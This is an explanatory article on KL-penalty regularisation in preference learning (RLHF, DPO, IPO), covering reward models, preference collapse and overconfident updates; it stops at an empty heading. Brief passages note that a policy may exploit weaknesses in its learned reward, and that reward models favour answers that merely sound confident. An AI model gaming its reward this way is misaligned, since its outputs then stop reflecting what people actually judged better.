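# KL regularisation in learning from preferences, and the overconfident updates it is meant to prevent

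## Learning a policy from comparisons, and where the KL penalty enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of which of several outputs is best. Developers apply it mostly to language models, after pretraining on large bodies of text and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate answers that people have written. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that qualities such as politeness, tone or creativity are hard to capture in a single correct answer, and that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

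The objective in RLHF usually combines a reward, which is a score learned from the comparisons, with a penalty that grows as the trained model moves away from a fixed earlier model. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this movement, hence the name KL regularisation. The penalty is meant to prevent overconfident updates, which are training steps that make the model favour some answers far more strongly than the data justify. Such updates can happen because a few thousand comparisons cover only a tiny part of what a language model can write, and the model is trained against a score fitted to that little data.

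Most RLHF implementations still included the KL penalty in 2026, according to Lambert's online textbook chapter *Regularization*. Recipes for training tool-using agents have begun to leave it out. Lambert cites the recipes for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 as examples in *Lecture 10*.

### From comparisons to a reward model

RLHF takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning. A state is what the model responds to. For a language model, it is the prompt and any text generated so far, and for a robot or a game player, it is a situation. A policy is the model treated as a probability distribution over responses in each state, and π(y | x) is the probability of response y in state x. The KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved from a fixed reference policy, π₀, which is usually the model before preference training.

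*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) set out the pipeline for language models. The researchers worked at OpenAI with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They drew four responses to each prompt from the reference policy. Hired labellers picked the best one. The researchers then fitted a reward model to those choices and trained the policy to earn high scores from it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. In some runs they also collected comparisons of the policy's newer responses during training and refitted the reward model.

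In two of their tasks, the model continued passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and about 5,000 comparisons were enough for each. For summaries of news articles and Reddit posts, they used as many as 60,000. The labels were noisy. When the researchers themselves picked the best of four outputs, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with the hired labellers on only 38% of the cheerful continuations and 46% of the Reddit summaries.

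The reward model takes a state and a response and returns one number, r(x, y). Developers usually build it from a pretrained language model, replacing the last layer with one that outputs a single score. To connect scores with choices they rely on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how people choose:

P(a preferred to b in state x) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

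Here σ is the logistic function, and the difference between the two scores is the margin. A margin of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance that a person prefers a, a margin of 1 to 73%, 2 to 88% and 4 to 98%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the formula. For a best-of-four choice, Ziegler and colleagues calculated the probability of each response being chosen by taking e to the power of its score and dividing by the sum of these exponentials over all four responses. This reduces to Bradley–Terry when there are only two responses.

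Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A person asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source, and the person preferred that answer. Training on this record widens the margin between the Ramaphosa answer and the Zuma answer. But a pairwise record like this doesn't show how much better the preferred answer was, or which feature of it (the right name, the caution, the extra length) led the person to prefer it.

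The comparisons also don't determine the absolute level of the scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response in a state leaves all the predicted choices the same, because the formula uses only the margins between scores. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of the alternatives.

Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), don't use a separate reward model. DPO fits the policy directly to the comparisons, with the logarithm of π(y | x) / π₀(y | x), multiplied by a constant, in place of the reward model's score. It therefore uses the reference policy π₀, just as the longer pipeline does.

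### KL divergence and the penalised objective

With a reward model in hand, the obvious course is to train the policy for the highest average score. The trouble, as Liu and colleagues explain, is that the learned score is imperfect, and an unconstrained policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit the score's weaknesses without getting any better. So developers charge for the drift. The KL divergence between two distributions P and Q is the average log-ratio of their probabilities, with the average taken over P:

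KL(P, Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The value is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not a true distance, since swapping P and Q changes the result. Take a state with only two possible responses, A and B:

| Reference (A / B) | Policy (A / B) | KL(policy, reference) | KL(reference, policy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 90% / 10% | 0.37 nats | 0.51 nats |
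| 50% / 50% | 99% / 1% | 0.64 nats | 1.61 nats |
| 99% / 1% | 50% / 50% | 1.61 nats | 0.64 nats |

RLHF uses KL(policy, reference), which practitioners call reverse KL. It is averaged over the policy's own responses, so it is large when, as Lambert puts it, the policy places substantial probability where the reference assigns little. In the bottom row, response B goes from 1% to 50%, which gives a KL of 1.61 nats. Dropping a response adds much less. If a policy starts from an even split and abandons B altogether, the KL rises only to ln 2, about 0.69 nats, whereas KL(reference, policy) grows without limit as the probability of B falls to zero. The usual penalty therefore strongly discourages responses that the reference would hardly ever produce, but only rather weakly discourages losing responses that it would have produced often.

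The full objective is

J(π) = average over states of ( average reward of π's responses − β · KL(π, π₀) )

where β sets the price of a nat in units of reward. Go back to the even split and suppose that A scores 1 and B scores 0. A policy that stays at the reference earns 0.5. With β = 1, moving to 90/10 nets 0.53 and moving to 99/1 nets 0.35, so near-certainty is worse than not moving at all. With β = 0.1 the same two policies net 0.86 and 0.93, and near-certainty wins. The scores are identical in both cases; only the price has changed. (The objective has an exact optimum, a reweighted version of the reference policy.)

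During training, the computation subtracts the penalty from the score of each sampled response:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model so that its scores had variance 1 on the reference policy's responses, and set β to 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit posts. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty takes 0.3 standard deviations off the score of a response that has become twenty times as probable as it was under the reference.

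Log-ratios add up over the tokens (word fragments) in a response, so modest shifts at each token make a large shift over the whole response. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to reach a divergence of 10 nats for the cheerful continuations, which were 24 tokens long. That is about 0.4 nats per token, or a factor of 1.5 in probability, and a factor of roughly 22,000 over the whole continuation.

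### Where the penalty came from

KL penalties were used before RLHF on language models. In KL control, a branch of control theory, an agent maximises a reward but is penalised for deviating from a prior policy. In earlier algorithms, that prior was the agent's policy from the previous iteration or a uniform distribution. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) used a trained sequence model instead. They trained a recurrent neural network on existing melodies, froze a copy of it, and trained a second network by reinforcement learning to follow rules of music theory, with a penalty on its KL divergence from the frozen copy. They did the same for strings that encode molecules, with rewards for properties such as drug-likeness. Their objective was the reward divided by a constant c, minus the KL divergence, which is equivalent to the objective above with c as β.

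That work used no human comparisons, but its motive also applies to learning from them. Jaques and colleagues wrote that "often the hand-crafted rewards cannot be fully trusted", and that data alone can be insufficient. The penalty let them use both rewards and data without treating either as a perfect measure of success.

*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) next applied the KL penalty to dialogue. It took its rewards from implicit signs of preference, such as the sentiment of a person's replies and the length of the conversation. The chatbot had to learn from a fixed batch of conversations with more than 40 earlier dialogue models, and could not try new replies on people during training. In that setting, noise in the value estimates leads to overconfidence, because choosing the action with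 the highest estimated value tends to select one whose value is overestimated. The errors are largest where data are scarcest. Because an agent confined to a fixed batch cannot try an action and correct the estimate, it goes on overvaluing actions about which it has almost no information. Penalising divergence from a pretrained model biases the choice towards actions that the batch is likely to contain.

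The same work splits the penalty into two terms:

−KL(π, π₀) = average of ln π₀(y | x) over π's responses + entropy of π(· | x)

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. The ln π₀ term raises the value of responses that are realistic by the reference's standard, and the entropy term rewards variety. The entropy term was included because dialogue models were known to collapse into a few repeated replies.

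Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from these two projects and combined it with a reward model trained on explicit human choices. They gave several purposes for it, including that it acts as an entropy bonus, as the split above shows, and that it keeps the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid. A reward model fitted to the reference policy's samples has no data on the different text that a heavily trained policy might write. They also collected fresh comparisons to address this problem, which helped with summaries but made little difference to the style tasks.

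In the style tasks, the penalty also served a purpose that has little to do with uncertainty. Labellers judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vivid, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, since they expected unconstrained optimisation to produce incoherent text. The reference policy therefore supplied a part of the task definition that more style comparisons would not have contained, however many were collected.

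### Three meanings of overconfidence

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, and overconfidence is one kind of miscalibration. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) observe in *Calibrated Preference Learning* that writers on RLHF use "calibration" in different senses, some applying it to the reward model and others to a language model's confidence in its answers. Overconfidence can also refer to the policy concentrating its probability on one response.

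A reward model is overconfident when the margins between its scores are too wide. If 70% of people prefer A to B, the margin should be about 0.85; a margin of 3 implies that 95% do. Standard reward models return a single score for each response and, as *RewardUQ* (2026) notes, don't account for the uncertainty that comes from training on a finite dataset. Thies and colleagues tested reward models on a benchmark with four candidate responses per question, converting the scores into probabilities that each candidate was the best. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect, so a model can rank responses well and still get the size of the margins wrong. The correlation was weaker for mathematics than for safety questions.

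A policy is overconfident when it concentrates too heavily on one response. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, describe a typical outcome of preference training, for a preferred response a and a rejected response b, with the inequality

π(a | x) / ( π(a | x) + π(b | x) ) > P(a preferred to b in state x)

The policy gives the preferred response a probability higher than the share of people who prefer it, which is called preference collapse. If 70% of people really do prefer A, a developer may reasonably want the policy to choose A every time. But the policy is overconfident if the 70% comes from only a handful of comparisons, or if the policy ought to serve the other 30% as well. A perfectly calibrated reward model does not prevent this, because a small β is enough to turn a moderate margin into near-certainty, as in the two-response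 example.

KL regularisation limits both how far the policy can act on an overconfident reward model and the concentration itself. A language model can also overstate how likely its answers are to be correct. This third problem may result from the other two, but it can also have other causes. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six open-weight models with their instruction-tuned versions on multiple-choice knowledge questions. Tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 13.1 points. Because instruction tuning combines supervised fine-tuning with preference training, we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the wider gap came from preference training.

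Xiao and colleagues suggest that a policy that has learned to collapse onto one response in conversation also collapses onto one letter in a multiple-choice question, whether or not the letter is right. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found another link between preference training and overconfidence. They asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10, and the ratings were spread out before preference training but bunched at the top after it. They then appended a high or a low confidence rating to otherwise identical answers. The reward models consistently gave the higher score to the answer with the higher rating, even when people had rejected that answer. A policy trained on such scores earns reward for sounding certain, even if its choice of answers has not narrowed.

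## How the penalty shapes the best policy

Under the penalised objective, the best policy is the reference policy reweighted by the reward:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here exp(z) means e to the power z, and Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all responses y, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. We can use this formula to calculate how far a given error in the reward moves the policy and how much of that movement a given β prevents.

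### Deriving the formula

The derivation takes one state at a time and assumes that the policy can adopt any distribution there. Leaving x out of the notation, the objective for that state is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ]

In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) finds the maximum in four steps using a Lagrange multiplier, a standard method for optimising variables that must add up to a fixed total.

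1. Add a sliver of probability to response y. J then changes at the rate r(y) − β · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ) − β.
2. The sliver has to come from some other response. If the rate were higher for one response than for another, moving probability from the second to the first would raise J. At the maximum the rates are therefore all equal, so r(y) − β · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ) = c, with the same constant c for every response.
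3. Solving for π(y) gives π₀(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) · exp( −c / β ).
4. The probabilities must add up to 1, so exp( c / β ) equals Z, and the formula follows.

The left side of the equation in step 2 is the penalised reward that training computes for each sampled response. At the best policy, every response earns the same penalised reward. A response with a high score has become more probable until the penalty cancels its advantage. (Solving the same equation for r expresses the reward through the policy, which is the identity behind DPO.)

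A second route shows that the optimum is unique. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, rewrites the objective as

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*. Raising J therefore moves the policy closer to a fixed target distribution, π*.

Adding a constant to every reward in a state leaves the best policy unchanged, because the normaliser Z cancels it, so the arbitrary level of a reward model's scores does no harm. The formula also treats each state separately, so it does not require the policy to prefer similar responses to nearly identical prompts.

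### What β does to a reward error

Suppose a state has three possible responses, to which the reference policy gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the reward model gives scores of 0, 1 and 3. At β = 1 the multipliers are exp(0) = 1, exp(1) ≈ 2.72 and exp(3) ≈ 20.1. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.60, 0.82 and 2.01. Dividing these products by their sum, 3.42, gives the best policy's probabilities of about 0.18, 0.24 and 0.59, so the response that was least likely under the reference policy becomes the most likely.

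At β = 0.25 the exponents become 0, 4 and 12, and the third response gets more than 0.99 of the probability. The KL divergence from the reference rises from 0.77 nats at β = 1 to 2.29. It can hardly go higher, since complete certainty on a response with reference probability 0.1 gives a divergence of ln 10, or 2.30 nats. At β = 0.25 the penalty for that divergence is only 0.58 units of reward, well below the third response's lead of 2 points over the next-best response.

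Now suppose that the score of 3 is a mistake and the third response really deserves 0. The effect is easiest to see in the odds between two responses, because Z cancels. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), which deals with image generators, uses this form:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [ π₀(a) / π₀(b) ] · exp( ( r(a) − r(b) ) / β )

If response a's score is too high by e, its odds against every other response grow by a factor of exp(e/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty. Here e is 3, so the factor is exp(3/β).

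| β | Third response, correct score | Third response, score too high by 3 | Factor on its odds | True average reward with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 21% | 2.7 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 7% | 59% | 20 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 93% | 403 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.6% | 99.9% | 163,000 | 0.001 |

Halving β squares the factor. The untrained reference has a true average reward of 0.30, so at β = 3 the policy still improves slightly despite the error. At β = 1 it is worse than the reference, although the average learned reward has risen from 0.6 to 2.0. A small β can work well if the reward model is accurate. With the correct score, the policy at β = 0.25 would pick the second response, which really is the best, 96% of the time.

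Only differences between errors matter, since an error shared by all the responses in a state cancels. Even small differences can have large effects at the values of β that developers use. With the values Ziegler and colleagues chose for summaries, an error of half a standard deviation multiplies a response's odds by about 150 at β = 0.1 and by about 17 million at β = 0.03. These figures assume the exact optimum, and a real training run may stop well short of it.

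Any one long response also starts from a tiny probability. If a response has reference probability p and all the others score the same, it becomes as likely as the rest combined once its score exceeds theirs by about β · ln(1/p). For a response with a probability of one in a billion, at β = 0.1, the required lead is 2.1. Because this lead grows only logarithmically as p falls, rarity under the reference gives limited protection against errors in the score, and a great deal depends on whether the error distribution has a heavy tail, which determines how often very large errors occur.

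### Preference collapse

At β = 0 the objective is just the average reward, which is highest when the policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two responses, one of which 51% of labellers prefer. An accurate reward model scores that response slightly higher (by 0.04 under Bradley–Terry). Without a penalty, the best policy gives it every time, which is the most extreme form of preference collapse because the preference of the other 49% has no influence.

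Collapse does not require β to be exactly zero. Under Bradley–Terry, the exponential of the margin is the odds that a person prefers one response to the other, so the formula becomes

policy odds = reference odds × (human preference odds)^(1/β)

When the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, the best policy at β = 1 reproduces the split in human preferences. At β = 0.1, the policy raises the odds to the tenth power, which turns 51/49 into 60/40 and 70/30 into more than 99/1. At β = 0.01, even a 51/49 split becomes 98/2.

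A larger β only partly solves the problem, because the formula also includes the reference odds. Suppose that 70% of people prefer response A to response B and the reward model is perfectly accurate, but the reference gives A only 1% of their combined probability. At β = 1, the best policy raises A's share to just over 2%. When Xiao and colleagues drew random pairs of responses with the language model Llama-2-7B, the reference's split was very often close to 0/100 or 100/0, while the reward model's preferences were much more spread out. Length may explain part of this, because a response's probability shrinks roughly exponentially with its number of tokens. A short answer can therefore be far more probable than a long one of equal quality.

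Xiao and colleagues also see a possible benefit in choosing β freely. Dividing by β rescales every margin, so it can correct a reward model whose margins are all too wide by a similar factor, but not an error in one response's score relative to the others.

According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the pressure to collapse comes from maximising average reward, and the KL penalty merely opposes it and needs careful tuning. The formula supports this, since any β above zero changes only how steep the exponential is.

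Even a very small penalty matters when several answers tie for the highest reward. In training on checkable problems, every correct answer may receive a reward of 1 and every wrong answer 0. With no penalty, all policies that give only correct answers are equally good, including one that always repeats the same answer. Dymetman proves that as a positive β shrinks towards zero, the best policy approaches the reference restricted to correct answers, which keeps their relative frequencies. If the reference gives the three correct answers probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%, these approach 20%, 44% and 36%.

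A real network may not be able to represent that distribution exactly, and Dymetman argues that a small β then pushes it towards collapse. Two imperfect policies illustrate this in a toy case with those three correct answers and two wrong ones. The first nearly copies the restricted reference but is wrong 7% of the time. The second is wrong only 2% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one correct answer. When β is below about 0.06, the second scores higher because its gain in correctness outweighs its larger KL penalty.

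### The objective as Bayesian inference

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. Bayesian inference starts with a prior distribution over possibilities, multiplies each probability by how well that possibility accounts for the evidence, and normalises the results to give a posterior. In RLHF, the reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the factor contributed by the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior.

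Their derivation takes this literally. Let exp(r(y)) be the probability that response y is acceptable, which requires that no reward be positive. (If the rewards have an upper limit, subtracting it from all of them meets the condition and leaves the policy unchanged.) If r(y) is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, Bayes' rule gives

P(y | inoffensive) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y) ) / Z

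This is the best policy at β = 1. It is the distribution of texts that the reference model would write, given that they are inoffensive. Training approximates it by reducing KL(π, π*), which statisticians call variational inference. Korbak and colleagues value this approach because it separates failures in which the target distribution is wrong from failures in which training does not reach it.

In this picture, β sets the weight of the evidence. Since exp(r/0.25) equals exp(r) to the fourth power, training at β = 0.25 counts the same evidence four times, as though four independent sources had supplied it. This gives overconfidence a fairly precise meaning, but it doesn't settle which β to use, and Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers limited guidance on that choice. The account also takes the reward model's output as given, so it doesn't protect against a faulty reward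 model. In the three-response example, training at β = 1 treats the mistaken score of 3 as genuine evidence with a weight of twenty to one.

Xiao and colleagues showed how much the prior can contribute by removing the reference and keeping only an entropy bonus. This amounts to a uniform prior over all strings of tokens, most of which are meaningless. With the small model OPT-1.3B, perplexity (a measure on which natural text scores low) exceeded 2,300, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. The gap was far smaller for Llama-2-7B, which scored 7.2 with only the entropy bonus and 5.5 with the KL penalty.

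The Bayesian result describes the policy that training converges to under the penalised objective. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts this result for an explicit penalty but doubts that it formally holds when developers omit the penalty and stop training at a chosen KL divergence.

People also disagree about whether a spread-out policy is desirable in itself. Korbak and colleagues argue that even with a perfect reward, developers would not want a language model to produce only the single best text, partly because a full distribution carries information about the model's uncertainty. Others think that a model with the right reward should give the best answer it can, and that a developer who wants variety should reward it. On this view, staying close to the reference is useful only as a safeguard against bad rewards.

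A further objection concerns models that act over many steps, such as an assistant that queries a search engine or holds a long conversation, because the results depend partly on an environment that the policy does not control. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 1, or gamble on an equal chance of +3 and −3. The reference policy picks each action half the time, and β is 1. The penalised objective uses the gamble's average reward, which is 0, so the best policy gambles 27% of the time. Bayes' rule applied to whole episodes instead weights each outcome by the exponential of its reward. The +3 outcome dominates, so 79% of the posterior falls on episodes with a gamble. An agent that gambled 79% of the time would be acting as if it could control the gamble's outcome.

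So the objection holds for the simple version of the Bayesian reading, except in deterministic environments, where the two calculations agree. In the modified reweighting formula, the best policy still multiplies the reference's probability for each action by an exponential, but the exponent contains the expected value of everything that follows, including future penalties. Concentration is also harder to call a defect in these settings, since agents are usually trained to settle on the best action in each state.

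### Responses the reference never gives

If the reference gives a response zero probability, so does the best policy, whatever the reward, because zero times any finite number is zero. The penalty also shows this, since the log-ratio ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ) has zero in its denominator, and giving the response any positive probability makes the penalty infinite at every β above zero. Similarly, in Bayesian inference, a hypothesis with a prior of zero still has zero probability after any evidence.

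If the third response in the earlier example has a reference probability of zero, and its 0.1 is shared between the other two in proportion to their probabilities, the policy at β = 0.25 picks the second response 96% of the time, whatever score the reward model gives the third. This helps if the third score is a mistake, but it also prevents the policy from learning the third response if that response is a real improvement.

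Exact zeros are unusual in language models, as Zhao points out, because the networks normally give every token some probability, but a whole response can still be extremely unlikely. Training samples responses from the current policy, which starts out as the reference, so a response with a probability of one in a trillion will almost certainly never be sampled and rewarded, even if the formula would give it most of the probability. DPO has a related problem because the log-ratio it uses as a reward is undefined where the reference probability is zero and, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), poorly calibrated where that probability is small.

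Conversely, if the reference gives every response some probability, so does the best policy. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents this as a proof that KL regularisation prevents collapse. The proof is correct, but the protection can be very weak. With the original reference and β = 0.25, the first response's probability falls from 60% to about one in 27,000.

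## How few and one-sided comparisons make updates overconfident

The reweighting formula takes the rewards as given, and the examples so far used only finite ones. When a developer fits a Bradley–Terry model to only a few comparisons, the best-fitting reward margin is often infinite, and then no value of β keeps the policy close to the reference policy.

### Unanimous labels

Suppose that 80% of people prefer response A to response B, and that three people compare the two. The chance that all three choose A is 0.8³, or 51%. Fitting the model then means finding the margin m that makes three choices of A as probable as possible. Their joint probability is σ(m)³, which is 0.68 at a margin of 2, 0.95 at 4 and 0.999 at 8. A wider margin always fits better, so the best fit is infinite, although the true margin is only ln 4, or about 1.39. Three labels can produce just four estimates, and none of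 them is close to the truth:

| Labels | Chance of this result | Best-fitting margin | Implied share preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three for A | 51.2% | +∞ | 100% |
| Two for A, one for B | 38.4% | 0.69 | 67% |
| One for A, two for B | 9.6% | −0.69 | 33% |
| Three for B | 0.8% | −∞ | 0% |

With ten labels, the chance that all of them favour A falls to 11%, and with twenty to about 1%. But developers rarely collect that many labels for the same pair. Hu, He and Wipf (2024) point out in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that some public preference datasets may have only two responses and one label for each prompt. A single label is always unanimous, so the best-fitting margin is infinite. If 80% of people prefer A, that margin wrongly favours B one time in five.

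Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the KL penalty cannot restrain the policy when the margin is infinite. Under the best policy, the odds of A against B are the reference odds multiplied by exp(margin/β). With the true margin of 1.39 and a very strong penalty, β = 10, a policy that starts from an even split moves only to 53/47. With an infinite margin it moves to 100/0, because infinity divided by 10, or by any other β, is still infinity.

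The KL penalty weakens well before the labels become unanimous. Bradley–Terry rewards are log-odds, so the reward margin grows by about 1 when the share of people who prefer A rises from 50% to 73%, and by about the same amount when it rises from 99% to 99.6%. A policy trained on these rewards gains about as much from the second increase as from the first, though the second reflects a change in only 0.6% of people's preferences.

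### The DPO loss and its gradient

DPO applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the policy itself, so a one-sided label affects the policy directly. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) gives the derivation, starting from the formula for the best policy.

1. Take the logarithm of π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x) and solve for the reward. This gives r(x, y) = β · ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β · ln Z(x).
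2. Subtract the reward of response b from that of response a. The term with Z(x) is the same for both and cancels, which is fortunate, because nobody can sum over all possible responses. The margin is therefore β · Δ, where Δ = ln( π(a | x) / π₀(a | x) ) − ln( π(b | x) / π₀(b | x) ).
3. Put this margin into the Bradley–Terry formula. The probability that a person prefers a to b becomes σ(βΔ).
4. Adjust the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a pair in which the labeller chose a, the loss is −ln σ(βΔ).

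Δ measures how much the policy has shifted towards a, relative to b, since training began. It starts at 0, and a Δ of 5 means the odds of a against b have grown by a factor of e⁵, or about 148.

The slope of the loss shows how hard each training step pushes on Δ:

slope = −β · σ(−βΔ)

At β = 0.1, the size of this slope is 0.05 at the start, 0.027 when Δ reaches 10 and 0.0007 when Δ reaches 50, by which point the odds have grown by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹. The slope shrinks as the policy more strongly favours the response labelled as better, but it never reaches zero or changes sign. Fisch and colleagues conclude that β can limit how fast training approaches the degenerate solution "but it cannot alter the final destination".

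Actual training runs stop before they get there. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, models this by assuming that a pair stops moving once its slope falls below some tolerance t, which stands for noise, a falling learning rate and the limited length of the run. Setting the slope equal to t gives

Δ at the end of training = (1/β) · ln( β/t − 1 )

for β above 2t. Below that value the first push is already too weak to matter, and the policy stays near the reference. As β rises, Δ climbs to a peak at about β = 4.6t and then declines. This differs from the usual picture, in which a smaller β always lets the policy move further.

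Kruzhilov checked the prediction by using plain gradient descent to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a four-billion-parameter language model, on the HelpSteer3 preference dataset. The KL divergence from the reference ended at 0.83 per token for β = 0.002 and 0.54 for β = 0.01, and at the smallest values of β the policy hardly moved. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW rescale the steps and partly hide the effect, but it reappeared with AdamW at very small β. With the tolerance Kruzhilov estimated here, about 0.0006, the formula gives a final Δ of about 51 at β = 0.1. This value is finite, but it depends on when the gradient becomes too small to move the policy much, and has little to do with how many people were asked.

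### The reward model as a partly accidental safeguard

Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and the older pipeline have the same best policy whenever the Bradley–Terry fit has a finite solution, so in theory DPO is no more prone to this problem. In practice, the two methods differ when the fit has no finite solution.

To fit unanimous labels perfectly, a reward model would need infinite margins. In practice, developers regularise the model and train it for a limited time, so it underfits the labels and its margins stay finite. If the margin is 4 and the developer sets β to 4, a policy that starts at an even split moves only to 73/27, so the KL penalty limits the update again. Azar and colleagues consider this underfitting crucial to keeping the final policy near the reference. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, so it lacks this protection and has to rely on measures such as early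 stopping.

This plausibly explains why RLHF with a reward model may be more robust, but their experiments compare DPO with their own remedy, not with the full RLHF pipeline. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) repeat the explanation in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*.

Developers also cannot count on a reward model to underfit. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a common failure in which Bradley–Terry reward models' predicted preference probabilities converge to 1. It proposes adding a KL term to the reward model's training objective, which makes the best-fitting margin finite. This term regularises the reward model's predictions and is separate from the penalty on the policy.

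### A finite target for the log-ratio

Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log-odds, which have no upper limit. Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), instead sets the reward of a response to the probability that a person prefers it to a response drawn at random from the source of the comparisons. This reward always lies between 0 and 1.

Take two responses that are equally common in the data, and suppose that everyone prefers A. Half the time the random opponent is B, and A wins. The other half it is A itself, which counts as a tie. A's reward is therefore 3/4 and B's is 1/4. At the best policy, Δ equals the difference in rewards divided by β, which is 1/(2β). The loss for a pair with preferred response a is

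( Δ − 1/(2β) )²

At β = 0.1 the target for Δ is 5, and at β = 1 it is 0.5. Once Δ passes the target, the slope of the loss changes sign, so training pushes the policy back towards the reference. If people disagree about a pair, the squared loss averages their votes. At β = 0.1, each vote for A counts as a target of +5 and each vote for B as −5, so an 80/20 split in favour of A gives a Δ of 3.

We can compare the exact optima of the two losses for a policy that starts from an even split:

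| Labels for one pair | P(A), DPO, β = 1 | P(A), IPO, β = 1 | P(A), DPO, β = 0.1 | P(A), IPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 for A | 67% | 54% | 99.9% | 84% |
| 80 of 100 for A | 80% | 57% | over 99.99% | 95% |
| 3 of 3 for A | 100% | 62% | 100% | 99.3% |
| 1 of 1 for A | 100% | 62% | 100% | 99.3% |

IPO makes β effective again, but the developer still has to choose it well. At β = 0.1, a single label is enough to move the policy to 99.3%. Like DPO, IPO has the same optimum for one label as for a hundred unanimous ones, so neither loss accounts for the amount of evidence. IPO limits the damage from a one-sided sample by restricting how far any sample can move the policy.

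Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on bandits, problems with a single state and a few possible actions. These involve no language model, but they isolate the mechanism. The clearest experiment compared each pair of three actions once. Action a beat both b and c, and b beat c. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on a at every β they tried. With IPO, the result depended on β. Solving the IPO loss for these three comparisons gives action a 96% of the probability at β = 0.1 and 45% at β = 1, compared with 33% under the reference policy.

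Two further experiments are harder to interpret. Azar and colleagues report that DPO drives the probability of an action with no wins to zero, whatever the value of β. This is right for an action that has lost a comparison, but their printed dataset for that run contains only a beating b and b beating a. Since c appears in neither comparison, the DPO loss gives no reason to change its probability. The other experiment has four actions with partly circular preferences. They report that DPO chose an action that beats one rival 99% of the time but loses to the other two 75% of the time, whereas IPO chose an action that beats every rival 75% of the time. But with the win rates they list, the exact DPO optimum favours the action IPO chose, because it has the highest average win rate. The case against DPO therefore rests mainly on the unanimous comparisons, where the algebra and the experiment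 agree.

Fisch and colleagues found that IPO has an odd property of its own. Suppose the data contain only a beating b and b beating c. At β = 0.1, IPO puts a and b 5 apart and b and c 5 apart, so a and c are 10 apart. Adding a comparison in which a beats c gives more evidence for a over c, yet it shrinks the gap between them to 6.7, because the new pair also has a target of 5 and 6.7 is the best compromise between the three targets. With a fixed target, a gap wider than the target counts as an error, even when other comparisons support it.

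Hu and colleagues prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that if a reference policy is already ideal for some prompts and poor for others, no loss in a broad family that includes DPO and IPO can improve the policy where it is poor without making it worse where it is ideal. This is because these losses apply the same regularisation to every prompt, however good the reference policy is on it.

### When both responses lose probability

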